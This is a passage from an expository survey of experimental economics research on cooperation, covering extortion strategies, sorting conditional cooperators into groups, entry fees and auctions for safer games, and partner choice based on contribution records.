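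Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment. Against the strong extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often earned 1.1 cents less per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants also said in a questionnaire that equality had affected their decisions.

Slow learning could explain some of the gap. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous programs were just as complex and rewarded cooperation just as much. But the generous programs were probably easier to learn from, because the strong one cooperated again 36 per cent of the time after a mutual defection. The extortioners never did, so a student could restart cooperation only by first accepting a payoff of zero. Many students may never have learned that this was worthwhile. Whatever the students' motives, the result shows that extortion earns less than generosity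 against inexperienced people.

People can also act as extortioners, with mixed success. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that subjects tried to get more than their partners but succeeded only where extortion was part of an equilibrium. Elsewhere, their attempts made cooperation break down. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) reports that human extortioners outscored their partners but earned less than generous players until the experimenters added a 10-euro bonus. Their partners often defected in protest, but this did not make the extortioners more cooperative.

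Power makes extortion more profitable. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), some players had more power than their partners. In one treatment, the 13 stronger players who extorted earned 27.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 cents for the 16 who did not. The extortioners' partners earned only 16.1 cents.

### What conditioning protects against

A Tit-for-Tat player is much harder to exploit than an unconditional cooperator. She can never finish more than T − S behind her partner, which is 5 points with the usual payoffs, however long the game lasts. After her partner exploits her, she defects until he has cooperated while she was defecting, and that round wins the 5 points back. The totals for a ten-round game show how little a defector can gain:

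| Partner's plan | Partner and Tit-for-Tat player earn | Partner and Grim player earn |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 |
| Defect in the last round only | 32 and 27 | 32 and 27 |
| Defect in the last two rounds | 30 and 25 | 30 and 25 |
| Defect and cooperate in turn | 25 and 25 | 9 and 29 |
| Always defect | 14 and 9 | 14 and 9 |

Against a conditional cooperator, only a player who waits until the last round to defect earns more than a steady cooperator, and she gains just 2 points. Against an unconditional cooperator, a player who always defected would earn 50 points and leave the cooperator with nothing.

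Tit-for-Tat, a strict form of conditional cooperation, also stops an extortioner from getting ahead, but both players lose the gains from cooperation. In a long game, a Tit-for-Tat player's average payoff equals her partner's, while an extortioner's strategy makes the extortioner's own gain over mutual defection three times her partner's. Both can be true only if neither player gains anything over mutual defection, so the two end up defecting.

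Withholding cooperation works much less well in a group, because a player cannot aim it at the free rider. In the Zurich group of three matchers and a free rider, each matcher earns 22 tokens and the free rider earns 32 when the matchers give 10 each. If one matcher stops giving, she saves 10 tokens and loses 4 from the project. The free rider and the other two matchers also lose 4 each, so two-thirds of the damage to others falls on people who were cooperating.

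If all three contributors stop, the free rider's payoff drops from 32 to 20 and theirs drop from 22 to 20. They were better off contributing together, even with a free rider in the group, but each of them earns more by withdrawing alone. The downward spiral results from many such withdrawals. Extortion is also harder in groups. According to *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* (2015), which extends Press and Dyson's theory to groups, the largest factor an extortioner can enforce tends to shrink as the group grows.

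This weakness may leave room for partial exploiters. In *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026) simulated the evolution of four types over 50,000 generations: conditional cooperators, unconditional cooperators, defectors and triangle contributors. Triangle contributors match the others' average up to half of the endowment, then reduce their contribution as the others give more. In some simulations the project's return rose steadily with contributions, as in Zurich. In others it jumped once the group had given about half of what it could, as when a hunt succeeds only if enough people join.

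With a steep jump, conditional cooperators made up about 96 per cent of the population in groups of four. In groups of 12, triangle contributors were the most common type, at 56 per cent, and 23 per cent were unconditional cooperators. In groups of 16, defectors were the most common type and cooperation fell to about 5 per cent. When Otsubo and colleagues removed the triangle contributors from the model, defectors took over in groups of nine or more.

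Triangle contributors help because a single unconditional cooperator among them can determine whether the project pays out. Suppose a group of 12 includes one unconditional cooperator, the marginal return is 0.4, and the payout jumps sharply when the average contribution passes one-half. The other 11 settle at giving 48 per cent of their endowment, which brings the group's average to 52 per cent, just enough for the project to pay out. The unconditional cooperator ends up with 4.8 times her endowment and each triangle contributor with 5.3 times. If she played like the others, the group would stay at or below half and nobody would end up with more than the endowment. She is exploited but still better off contributing, whereas a lone cooperator among 11 defectors would only lose money.

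The model shows that partial exploitation can be stable, but not that this explains the triangle contributors in experiments. The mechanism fails if triangle contributors start to cut their contributions before the group reaches the jump, and nobody knows whether real people adjust their turning point to the game. The mix of types in experiments is also quite different from the model's. Triangle contributors make up about a tenth of the people in the pooled contribution tables, and unconditional cooperators, on whom they depend in the model, are very rare.

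## Putting cooperators together: groups composed by the experimenter

If everyone in a conditional cooperator's group is like her, she has no free riders to withhold cooperation from. In ordinary life she has to find such people herself, perhaps by paying to join a safer group or by choosing partners with a good record. In the laboratory, experimenters can measure how cooperative people are and put similar people together.

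Gächter and Thöni (2005), in *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, grouped cooperators together in an experiment with 231 first-semester students at the University of St. Gallen. The students first played a one-shot public-goods game in groups of three, with 20 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.6. They knew that another part would follow but not what it was, so they had no reason to contribute just to look cooperative.

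The experimenters then ranked everyone in the session by contribution. The three highest contributors formed one group, the next three another, and so on. Students learned how the groups were formed and what their new groupmates had contributed, and then played ten rounds together. In control sessions, the groups for the ten rounds were random.

### Better than the luckiest random groups

In the one-shot game, members of the top third of sorted groups had given 18.1 tokens on average, those in the middle third 10.1 and those in the bottom third 0.8. Comparing the top groups with the average random group would prove little, because many random groups contain free riders. Gächter and Thöni therefore also divided the random groups into thirds, according to what each group went on to contribute over the ten rounds. The best third shows what cooperators can achieve when chance gives them good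 company. The average contributions over the ten rounds were:

| | Sorted groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Top third | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Middle third | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| Bottom third | about 8 | about 5 |
| All groups | 13.9 | 9.5 |

(The figures for the bottom third follow from the others.)

The top sorted groups gave 4.3 tokens more than the best random ones. This comparison favors random matching, because it selects the random groups that did well for any reason. But sorting would create part of this gap even if everyone always gave a fixed amount, and it would lower the bottom groups to match. Three people from the most cooperative third of a session end up together by chance less than once in 27 draws, so even the best of the 17 random groups probably included less cooperative members.

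The last row of the table avoids this problem. If each person's contribution were fixed, sorting people into groups would leave the overall average unchanged. It rose from 9.5 to 13.9, so people changed how much they gave in response to who was in their group. The top groups mostly kept giving what they had given in the one-shot game, while the middle and bottom groups gave much more than before. Gächter and Thöni suggest that people in the middle groups were willing to cooperate but wary, and lost their caution once they saw that the strong free riders were in other groups.

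In other sessions, players could punish each other after every round, paying one token to take three from a groupmate. Punishment raised contributions in random groups from 9.5 to 16.4 tokens. The top sorted groups hardly used punishment, and it did not change their contributions. Without it, they contributed as much as the best random groups did with it, and they saved the cost of punishing. Among the least cooperative people, punishment worked worse in sorted groups than in random ones. The bottom sorted groups punished the most and still gave only 8.8 tokens, compared with 14.1 in the bottom third of random groups.

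### Free riders left to themselves

The bottom groups contributed somewhat more than the worst random groups, although Gächter and Thöni had predicted that they would contribute less. The difference narrowly missed significance. In the last round, the bottom groups stopped contributing almost completely.

Free riders have a selfish reason to want cooperation when nobody else will provide it. If all three members contribute everything, each earns 36 tokens a round instead of 20. If only two do, they still earn 24 each, while the third earns 44. Gächter and Thöni suggest that members of these groups saw there was nobody to exploit and concluded that they had to cooperate to earn more.

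Their other suggestion is that free riders may be unsure of their groupmates' types. Someone who gave nothing in the one-shot game may be a conditional cooperator who expected little from others. If free riders think one of their groupmates is such a person, they can profit from encouraging her contributions until the ninth round, as in the model of Kreps and colleagues.

Nagatsu, Larsen and colleagues (2018), in *Making good cider out of bad apples*, tried to distinguish between these explanations at Aarhus University. They used contribution tables to identify selfish people, which removes most of the doubt about whether some were only pessimistic, and paired them with each other for ten rounds with a marginal return of 0.75. Some pairs knew that both members were selfish and others did not. The informed pairs contributed slightly less, so knowing that there was nobody to exploit was not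 enough to make them cooperate.

The players then changed partners and played ten more rounds. This time, before each round, they told their partner how much they expected the partner to contribute. Contributions in the informed pairs rose to match or exceed those of conditional cooperators, then fell to zero in the last round. Uninformed pairs did not respond this way. Nagatsu and colleagues conclude that selfish people cooperate when they know there is nobody to exploit and believe their partner has drawn the same conclusion.

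There were only five informed pairs and four uninformed ones. The reported probability of 0.008 is the lowest the test can give with so few pairs, which means every informed pair gave more than every uninformed one. The difference is therefore hard to attribute to chance, but the result needs repeating with more people. In St. Gallen the players could not exchange expectations, though they had seen one another's first contributions, and doubt about types may explain the rest.

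### Sorted pairs in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

The St. Gallen students played the repeated game only once, so they had little chance to learn from it. Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025), in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, gave participants much more practice. In several experiments in Cologne and Bonn, 1,074 students played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation paid €15, mutual defection €10, exploiting a cooperator €25 and being exploited nothing.

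The students first played a one-shot sequential version and stated how they would respond to each possible first move. Kölle and colleagues classed the 44 per cent who would return cooperation as prosocial and the rest as selfish. The prosocial group consisted of conditional cooperators, who made up 40 per cent of all students (much as in the comparable Nottingham and Mechanical Turk game), and another 4 per cent who would cooperate whatever the first mover did.

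The students then entered groups of about ten people who were all prosocial, all selfish or a mixture. They played 20 indefinitely repeated games, each with a new partner from the group. In the main experiment they knew the group's composition, and each round had a 0.6 probability of being followed by another. With these payoffs, money-maximisers can sustain cooperation only if that probability is at least 0.67, so a group of them should defect throughout. Prosocial players who know each other's type can cooperate at any continuation probability, because each prefers to return her partner's cooperation even in the last round. They can also end up defecting if they expect each other to defect, so they still have to trust one another.

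Kölle and colleagues varied the experiment by not announcing the composition, and by raising the continuation probability to 0.8. The shares of players who cooperated in the first round of a game were:

| Continuation probability | Composition announced | Prosocial groups | Mixed groups | Selfish groups | Midpoint of prosocial and selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Yes | 72% | 35% | 18% | 45% |
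| 0.6 | No | 68% | 46% | 22% | 45% |
| 0.8 | Yes | 85% | 67% | 40% | 63% |

Prosocial groups cooperated four times as often as selfish groups when the continuation probability was 0.6, and twice as often when it was 0.8. Selfish groups more than doubled their cooperation between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.8 even money-maximisers can sustain cooperation, but it is risky because, with these payoffs, cooperating earns at least as much as defecting only if the partner is at least as likely to play Grim as Always Defect. The gap between the groups at 0.8 shows that social preferences matter even where self-interest could support cooperation.

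The selfish groups also help to explain the St. Gallen free riders. In the main experiment, 27 per cent of selfish players cooperated in the first round of the first game, but on average only 11 per cent cooperated in the first round of the last ten games. Free riders may therefore cooperate partly because they are inexperienced, although Kölle's players also had less to gain from cooperating, since their games lasted only about two and a half rounds on average.

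The estimated strategies fit the groups' labels reasonably well. In prosocial groups, Tit-for-Tat accounted for 40 per cent, Grim for 20 per cent and Always Defect for 26 per cent. In selfish groups, Always Defect accounted for 70 per cent. Its 26 per cent share in prosocial groups shows that someone who returns a stranger's cooperation may still be unwilling to cooperate first.

Kölle and colleagues also checked what their classification measures. Prosocial and selfish students did equally well on an intelligence test, which doesn't support the idea that prosocial people had misunderstood the game. In another task, students divided 50 balls between two urns, and an arbitrary rule told them to use the urn that paid less. Prosocial students put an average of 23 balls in that urn, compared with 15 for selfish students. The sequential game may therefore partly measure a general willingness to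 follow rules, as supporters of the norm explanation would expect.

### Who gains from sorting

The last column of the table shows how sorting affects overall cooperation. In the main experiment, the mixed groups were on average half prosocial and half selfish, and putting the same people into separate groups would raise overall cooperation from 35 to 45 per cent. Cooperation was 46 per cent in mixed groups and 45 per cent in separate groups when the composition was not announced, and 67 and 63 per cent at a continuation probability of 0.8. If the mixed groups in those experiments were also about half and half, separating people did not raise overall cooperation.

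A plausible reason is that selfish players in mixed groups will copy Tit-for-Tat if the game is likely to continue, so the prosocial players do not need protection from them. When the probability of continuing is only 0.6, selfish players have little reason to copy it, and the prosocial players withdraw. But the differences between experiments are small enough to be partly chance, and Kölle and colleagues note that the benefit of sorting depends on how long the interaction lasts and what people know.

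A public-goods experiment with 240 people also found no overall gain from sorting. In *Assortment, but not knowledge of assortment, affects cooperation and individual success*, Junikka, Molleman and colleagues ranked people by their average contribution over ten rounds with changing groups of four, then had them play 15 rounds in fixed groups, either sorted by rank or random. Compared with people of the same rank in random groups, sorted people at the top tended to give more and those at the bottom gave less, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

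In sorted groups, people who had given more in the first ten rounds nevertheless earned more in the next 15, whereas in random groups they did not. The St. Gallen result, in which the bottom groups also gave more, seems to be the exception. One difference is that a single low contribution can come from a pessimist, while a low average over ten rounds more often reflects habitual free riding.

### Does it matter whether people know?

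Gächter and Thöni could not separate the effect of being in a cooperative group from the effect of being told so. Their top groups might have succeeded because the announcement reassured everybody. Later experiments suggest that the announcement adds little. In Kölle's prosocial groups, cooperation was 72 per cent with it and 68 per cent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

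Junikka and colleagues found no significant difference in any tier between sorted groups that knew about the ranking and sorted groups that did not. In the first round after sorting, informed people in the top tier gave 17.7 tokens and uninformed ones 15.6. With only 20 people in each condition, the true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to more than five tokens, so a moderate benefit from reassurance remains possible. Junikka and colleagues suggest that people tend to assume others are like themselves, in which case the announcement would only confirm what they already believed.

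Reviewers disagree about the result of another test. De Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2015), in *One bad apple?*, used contribution tables to identify people's types, formed them into groups of three, and told some groups their members' types. Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2019), in their survey and meta-analysis *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas*, report that this information raised contributions only when all three members were conditional cooperators. Junikka and colleagues read the same experiment as finding no effect in sorted groups.

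### How much decline is left

If free riders caused the decline in contributions, groups of cooperators should keep contributing. The top St. Gallen groups did: their median contribution was still 20 tokens in the last round, when contributions in the random groups had collapsed.

Guido and colleagues describe a similar outcome in an experiment by Burlando and Guala, who used four tasks to classify people and regrouped them a week later without telling them. The groups of conditional cooperators contributed almost everything until round 19 of 20.

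Other sorted groups did decline. Junikka and colleagues found that contributions fell in every tier, though only slightly in the top one. In Kölle's main experiment, cooperation in the first round fell from 81 per cent in the first game to an average of 66 per cent in the last ten in prosocial groups, and from 47 to 29 per cent in mixed groups. Prosocial groups lost about a fifth of their initial cooperation and mixed groups almost two-fifths, but the falls in percentage points were similar (15 and 18). Sorting raised the starting level much more than it slowed the decline. In a longer version with 40 games, prosocial groups still cooperated 61 per cent of the time in the second half, so the decline did not end in general defection.

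Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the experimenters chose the cooperators. Imperfect matching of others' contributions, which Fischbacher and Gächter blame for the decline, can reduce cooperation even in a group without free riders. Kölle's groups included anyone who would return cooperation, even people who expected little of it from others. Gächter and Thöni selected people who had given nearly everything without knowing what others would do, so their top groups consisted of willing cooperators who also expected others to cooperate.

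Optimism about others' contributions may matter as much as willingness to match them. Chaudhuri, Paichayontvijit and Smith (2017), in *Belief heterogeneity and contributions decay among conditional cooperators in public goods games*, argue that contributions can fall because some conditional cooperators start out optimistic and others pessimistic. These differences alone would not lower the group's average. Suppose three people begin by giving 20, 10 and 0 tokens, and each then gives exactly what the other two gave on average in the previous round. They give 5, 10 and 15 in the second round and 12.5, 10 and 7.5 in the third, so the average stays at 10. It falls only if people match imperfectly, or if disappointed optimists cut their contributions faster than surprised pessimists raise theirs. A group of optimists who match closely avoids both problems, but experimenters will not reliably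 form one by selecting people only for their willingness to return cooperation.

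## Paying for a safer game: can a price separate cooperators from defectors?

People can sort themselves without an experimenter to group them, most simply by staying out of games they expect to go badly. Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, let subjects either play a Prisoner's Dilemma or leave with nothing. Those who played made money if their partner cooperated and lost money if their partner defected.

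Cooperators will stay more often than defectors if people expect others to behave as they would themselves. Someone who intends to cooperate expects to meet a cooperator and plays, while someone who intends to defect expects a defector and leaves. The results were consistent with this: when subjects could leave, total earnings were higher and cooperators did better relative to defectors. Orbell and Dawes attribute the difference to cooperators' greater willingness to play, since subjects showed no ability to recognise and avoid defectors.

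This kind of sorting requires cooperators to expect much more cooperation than defectors do, because a defector with the same expectations as a cooperator always has more to gain from playing. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 2 and exploiting a cooperator earns 3, while mutual defection costs each player 1 and being exploited costs 2. A cooperator should play if she thinks her partner is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate, and a defector if he thinks it more than 25 per cent likely. An earlier paper, *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?* (1984), predicted that cooperators would leave more often if everyone cared only about money. In its experiment they did not, which would make sense if their optimism about their partners made up for their lower payoffs.

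In *Entry or Exit?*, Nosenzo and Tufano (2015) classified 382 students in Nottingham by their choices as second movers in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperators expected 48 per cent of the others to return cooperation, while free riders expected 31 per cent to do so. The students then played a one-shot public-goods game in pairs. Two full contributors earned 80 points each, and two free riders earned 60 each. When a free rider was paired with a full contributor, the free rider earned 100 points and the contributor earned 40.

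Some pairs could take a fixed payment instead of playing. When the payment was 61 points, 86 per cent of students chose to play, and when it was 70 points, half did. Those who played contributed 22 per cent of their tokens in both cases, the same as students who had to play. Cooperators were no more likely to enter than free riders, and the only trait that clearly predicted entry was willingness to take risks.

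The measured gap in expectations was probably too small for an exit payment to make free riders leave while cooperators stayed. If people gave either everything or nothing, a cooperator who expected 48 per cent of others to cooperate would earn 59 points on average by playing, and a free rider who expected 31 per cent would earn 72. If staying out paid 70 points, the free rider should play and the cooperator should leave. An exit option can also keep the two extremes together. In a trust game, where one player sends money and the other decides how much to return, Feess and Kerzenmacher (2023), in *Sorting of trustees*, found that the most and the least reciprocal recipients stayed, while those in between tended to take the exit payment.

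Leaving after the partner has moved works differently. *Social Dilemmas*, a review (Kerr 2012), concludes that exit options generally raise cooperation, but Nosenzo and Tufano point out that in most such experiments players had already seen how others behaved. They therefore ran another treatment in which each student saw her partner's contribution and could then cancel the game, leaving both with 61 points. Contributions rose to 47 per cent. Contributors could make sure of at least 61 points, and free riders risked cancellation, since students who had given more than their partner cancelled 80 per cent of the time. But somebody cancelled in 76 per cent of pairs, so contributions stood in only about a quarter of them.

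### Bidding for insurance

Anyone who leaves a game also leaves no record of how she would have played it. Bohnet and Kübler (2005), in *Compensating the cooperators*, avoided this problem by having everyone play one of two versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs in cents were:

| | Ordinary version | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 350 each | 350 each |
| Both defect | 150 each | 150 each |
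| One defects on a cooperator | 500 and 0 | 500 and 100 |

The safer version reduces a cooperator's loss from meeting a defector. Defecting earns more in both versions, whatever the partner does.

The 252 subjects, students in the Boston area, played five rounds, each with a new partner. In the control treatment the experimenters assigned the versions. In the other treatments everyone began with the ordinary version and could bid for a place in the safer one. The highest bidders won and paid the highest losing bid. Two treatments had a new auction in every round, with places for about 60 per cent of players in one and a third in the other. The last treatment had a single auction, with places for about a third of players, and everyone stayed in the same version for all five rounds.

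Cooperation in the first round was as follows, with the auction sessions pooled:

| Treatment | Players | Ordinary version | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions assigned | 48 | 42% | 29% |
| Many places, auction every round | 72 | 4% | 48% |
| Few places, auction every round | 78 | 27% | 54% |
| Few places, one auction | 54 | 26% | 55% |

Insurance alone did not clearly raise cooperation, since the difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The auctions created a large gap in cooperation between the versions by changing which version cooperators played. Overall cooperation was about a third with or without the auctions.

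Another possible explanation is that a high price reassures buyers. A round of mutual defection pays 150 cents, so nobody would sensibly pay more than that for one, and buyers might conclude that others who paid such a price intend to cooperate. Bohnet and Kübler reject this explanation because the price made little difference to cooperation. With many places, the first-round price was between 25 and 85 cents and 48 per cent of buyers cooperated. With few places and repeated auctions, it was between 225 and 300 cents and 54 per cent cooperated.

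### One bad meeting

About half the players in the safer version still defected, and cooperators who met a defector in the first round were much less likely to cooperate again. Of the 86 people who cooperated in the first round, 32 met another cooperator, and 75 per cent of these cooperated at least once more. The other 54 met a defector, and only 24 per cent of them ever cooperated again. This was about the same as the rate among first-round defectors, 24 to 29 per cent of whom cooperated later.

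By the fifth round, cooperation in the safer version had fallen to between 10 and 20 per cent in all three auction treatments. Defectors who bought their way in later cannot be the main reason, because cooperation fell just as fast in the treatment with only one auction, where nobody could enter after the first round.

Cooperators tried to stay together. In the treatments with repeated auctions, 40 per cent of players who had just been exploited in the ordinary version moved to the safer one, compared with 12 to 23 per cent of those who had defected. In the safer version, only 7 per cent of players left after mutual cooperation, compared with about a quarter after other outcomes.

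### Why defectors bid too

When the auction offered many places in the safer version, it attracted 21 of the 22 people who cooperated in the first round. But there were 44 places, so defectors filled the other 23.

With few places and repeated auctions, cooperators could have filled 24 of the 26 places, but they held only 14. The payoffs help explain why. Suppose a share *a* of players cooperate in the ordinary version and a share *b* in the safer one. Someone who cooperates in both versions earns 100 + 250*b* − 350*a* cents more in the safer one, and someone who defects in both earns 350(*b* − *a*) cents more.

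| Cooperation in the ordinary version | Cooperation in the safer version | Cooperator's gain from a place | Defector's gain from a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 70 | 0 |
| 10% | 60% | 215 | 175 |
| 0% | 100% | 350 | 350 |

If partners cooperate equally often in both versions, only cooperators value the safer one, because only they need protection against a partner who defects. Once cooperators start to gather there, defectors want to follow them. The safer version is worth 100 × (1 − *b*) more to cooperators than to defectors, so the difference shrinks as sorting improves and disappears when sorting is complete.

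A difference of 40 cents is also small compared with bidders' mistakes. In the treatment with few places and repeated auctions, the cooperation rates made a first-round place worth about 140 cents to a cooperator and 94 to a defector, but the winners paid at least 225. Prices moved towards the true value over the five rounds, but by then little cooperation remained.

The table also overstates how much cooperators gain from the safer version, because it assumes that they would cooperate in the ordinary version too. A conditional cooperator who expects only 10 per cent of players to cooperate in the ordinary version will probably defect there and earn 185 cents on average. By cooperating in the safer version, where 60 per cent cooperate, she would earn 250 cents, a monetary gain of 65 cents compared with the defector's 175.

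### The condition for a separating price

A price separates cooperators from defectors if a cooperator would gain at least the price by entering and a defector would gain less. Both gains must be calculated for a group made up only of cooperators, because that is the group a separating price would produce.

In Bohnet and Kübler's game, a defector who enters a group of conditional cooperators earns 500 cents instead of 150, a gain of 350. A conditional cooperator who enters earns 350 instead of the 150 she would get by defecting among defectors, a gain of 200. The entry price would have to be above 350 cents to keep defectors out and below 200 to attract conditional cooperators, which is impossible if both care only about money. Separation is possible only if mutual cooperation is worth at least 150 cents more to a conditional cooperator than the money it pays, which is the amount she gives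 up by not exploiting a cooperative partner.

Holdahl and Wu (2026), in *Institutional Screening and the Sustainability of Conditional Cooperation*, build this extra value into a model and ask whether conditional cooperators can survive over many generations. Their 2023 preprint gives the full model. People meet in pairs to play a one-shot sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, and each is equally likely to move first. Defectors care only about money. A conditional cooperator values mutual cooperation at its money payoff plus α, and α is larger than T − R, so she always returns cooperation. Each type multiplies according to the money it earns, so α doesn't directly affect how fast conditional cooperators multiply.

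If people can see each other's type, conditional cooperators pair up with one another and take over the population. If they cannot, defectors exploit the conditional cooperators, whose share of the population falls. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an α of 3, it falls to less than a sixth. Conditional cooperators then no longer prefer to cooperate first, so everyone defects and earns 1. The shares stop changing, and the remaining conditional cooperators never cooperate.

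An institution can sell entry to a special zone, or a label that only buyers may carry. Before the fee, a defector who entered would earn 3 when he moved first, by cooperating, and 5 when he moved second, by defecting. He would average 4, compared with 1 outside, a gain of 3. A conditional cooperator gains 2 + α, or 5. Any fee between 3 and 5 therefore separates the two types, and Holdahl and Wu assume that the institution charges the lowest such fee.

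Everyone inside the zone cooperates and earns 3, but after paying the fee of 3 a member has 0, while a defector outside has 1. The institution returns the fees to everyone in equal shares, which leaves the gap unchanged. Members are happier than defectors but have fewer descendants, so the fee eventually eliminates conditional cooperators even though it protects them from defectors.

Holdahl and Wu's solution is to let children inherit part of the membership, as citizens' children usually inherit citizenship. If descendants pay only a fraction 1 − p of the fee, members have more money than defectors if p is above

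(T − R)/(R + T − 2P),

which is one-third with these payoffs.

The institution must also want to keep the types apart. It cares only about the total satisfaction of the present generation, and separation has a cost. Once more than a third of the population are conditional cooperators, even defectors cooperate when they move first. A defector who exploits such a first mover produces a total of 5 for the pair, whereas two defectors left to themselves produce 2. Separation pays only if the cooperators' extra satisfaction makes up for this loss. If descendants get a large enough discount, the outcome depends on α:

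| Extra value of mutual cooperation (α) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Between 2 and 3 | The share of conditional cooperators fluctuates around one-third |
| Between 3 and 9 | They take over if their share starts above 3/α, and otherwise fluctuate around one-third |
| 9 or more | They take over from any starting point |

An α of 9 is very high. A person with this α values mutual cooperation at 12 when it pays her 3 in money, so she would refuse to exploit a partner even for nearly four times that payment. In the 64-game experiment in Nottingham, only 20 per cent of second movers returned cooperation when defecting paid twice as much.

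The result also depends heavily on two further assumptions. One is that children always share their parents' type. If a member's child could be a defector, he could enter at the discounted fee. With p at one-half, he would pay 1.5 to gain 3, and the zone would fill with the defectors the full fee was meant to exclude.

The other is that conditional cooperators enjoy cooperating, rather than dislike the alternative. A person who returns cooperation because she would feel bad about being far ahead, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model, makes the same choices when she moves second. But she values mutual cooperation at exactly 3, so she gains only 2 from entering the zone. A defector gains more, and would therefore pay any flat fee that she would. Experimenters who classify people by their second-mover choices cannot tell which kind of conditional cooperator they have found.

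### Costs that fall harder on free riders

A flat fee costs everyone the same, but a price can also be designed so that cooperators lose less than defectors. In *Endogenous group formation via unproductive costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2013), subjects in a public-goods game could join groups in which the tokens they kept were worth less. If a kept token is worth 0.8 instead of 1, someone who keeps all 20 loses 4, while someone who contributes everything loses nothing. Conditional cooperators tended to join these groups and free riders tended to refuse, and the members earned more.

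Contributing costs less when kept tokens are worth less, which explains part of that success without any sorting. With a marginal return of 0.4, a contributed token would cost its owner 0.4 instead of 0.6. The lower value of kept tokens would also fail to deter a free rider who was confident that the others would contribute. In a group of four whose other members gave everything, he would earn 24 from the project and 16 from his own tokens, twice what he would earn among free riders in an ordinary group. The free riders who stayed away may have doubted that the others would contribute.

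Brekke, Hauge and colleagues (2011), in *Playing with the good guys*, used charity instead. Subjects chose between groups in which each member received a fixed extra payment and groups in which that payment went to the Red Cross. Many chose the Red Cross groups, where contributions started higher and stayed high, while contributions in the other groups declined as usual. Giving up the payment costs everyone the same amount, but people who care about others get something for it, and a price needs this property to separate cooperators from defectors. The experiment is also much better evidence for lasting separation than the auction, where cooperation collapsed within five rounds.

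Such groups might not survive once outsiders learned how well they were doing. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), a theoretical study, finds that a costly signal of cooperativeness has only a temporary advantage, because its success attracts exploiters until the signal stops working.

No experiment seems to have tested the parts of Holdahl and Wu's model that decide its long-run outcome, which are a fee based on what each type would gain and discounted membership passed on to newcomers. A simpler experiment, testing only the first step, would classify people from their choices as second movers and then ask them to bid for entry to a group of known conditional cooperators. Payoffs would be the same inside the group as outside, so that bids reflected the value of good company and not the value of insurance. Bohnet and Kübler's bids combined the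 two. If conditional cooperators outbid free riders, a separating price exists. If free riders bid more, as the money payoffs imply they should, cooperators will need another way to keep them out.

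## Choosing partners by their record or by talking to them

Charging for entry does little to keep out free riders who gain more from entering than cooperators do. Cooperators can instead check people's past choices and refuse to deal with those who kept everything. But if a good record brings good partners, free riders have a reason to build one too. When cooperation rises in an experiment with partner choice, cooperators may have found one another, or free riders may be cooperating to be chosen.

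### Ranking the people in the room

Page, Putterman and Unel (2005), in *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments*, let subjects choose their groupmates in a 20-round game. Each session had 16 people in groups of four. After every three rounds, each subject saw the average contribution so far of each of the other 15 and could pay a small fee to rank as many of them as she wished, with 1 for the person she most wanted in her group. The computer grouped the four people whose rankings of one another had the lowest total, then repeated this with the rest.

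Contributions rose, and each group gave more than the one the computer formed after it, down to the group left over at the end.

This pattern alone does not show why people gave. A selfish person who understood the rule would also have contributed, to get into a group worth exploiting later. The last round is more informative, because a good record can no longer help. In Kamei and Putterman's *Play it Again* (2013), 88 per cent of people in the sessions without partner choice gave nothing in the last round. With partner choice, just under 40 per cent of the quarter of people in the best groups gave nothing, as did 23 per cent of the next quarter and 20 per cent of the third.

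So the best groups had the most people who stopped giving at the end, as one would expect if imitators had tried to get into them. With only 16 people in each quarter, that difference could easily be chance. The gap between 88 per cent and the other three figures is much too large to be chance, and imitation cannot explain it either, since nobody had anything left to gain by giving. Some of these people must have been willing to cooperate and have expected the same of their groupmates.

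Page and colleagues compared behaviour in the middle and last rounds and concluded that most of their subjects were conditional cooperators and a minority were money-maximisers. Leaving aside anyone who gave by mistake, the number of subjects who gave in the last round is a minimum estimate of the number of conditional cooperators, because conditional cooperators also stop giving when they expect others to stop. This probably happened in the sessions without partner choice, where the same kind of people looked almost uniformly selfish.

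### How much of the record others can see

Kamei and Putterman varied what people could learn about one another. Their 250 students at Brown University played in pairs drawn from fixed sets of ten. Each student had 10 tokens a round, and the marginal return was 0.65 or 0.85. Before every round, the computer randomly split each set into two groups of five, and each student ranked the five in the other group. It then paired the two students who ranked each other most highly, and repeated this among those left until everyone had a partner.

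Some students saw each candidate's average contribution in all earlier rounds. Others saw an average of roughly half of those rounds, which the computer picked at random. The rest saw no records and could go only by their memory of people they had already played with. The average contributions, in tokens, were:

| Marginal return | No records | Half of the rounds | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
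| 0.85 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 7.4 |

Everyone in the experiment could rank partners, so the table shows the effect of information, not of being able to choose. Seeing half of the record had nearly as much effect as seeing all of it. One reason may be that nobody knew in advance which rounds would be shown, so cheating in any of them was risky.

Better records also produced closer matching. With full records, a student whose past average was one token higher had a partner whose average was about half a token higher. With the higher marginal return, this relationship was almost four times as strong as without records.

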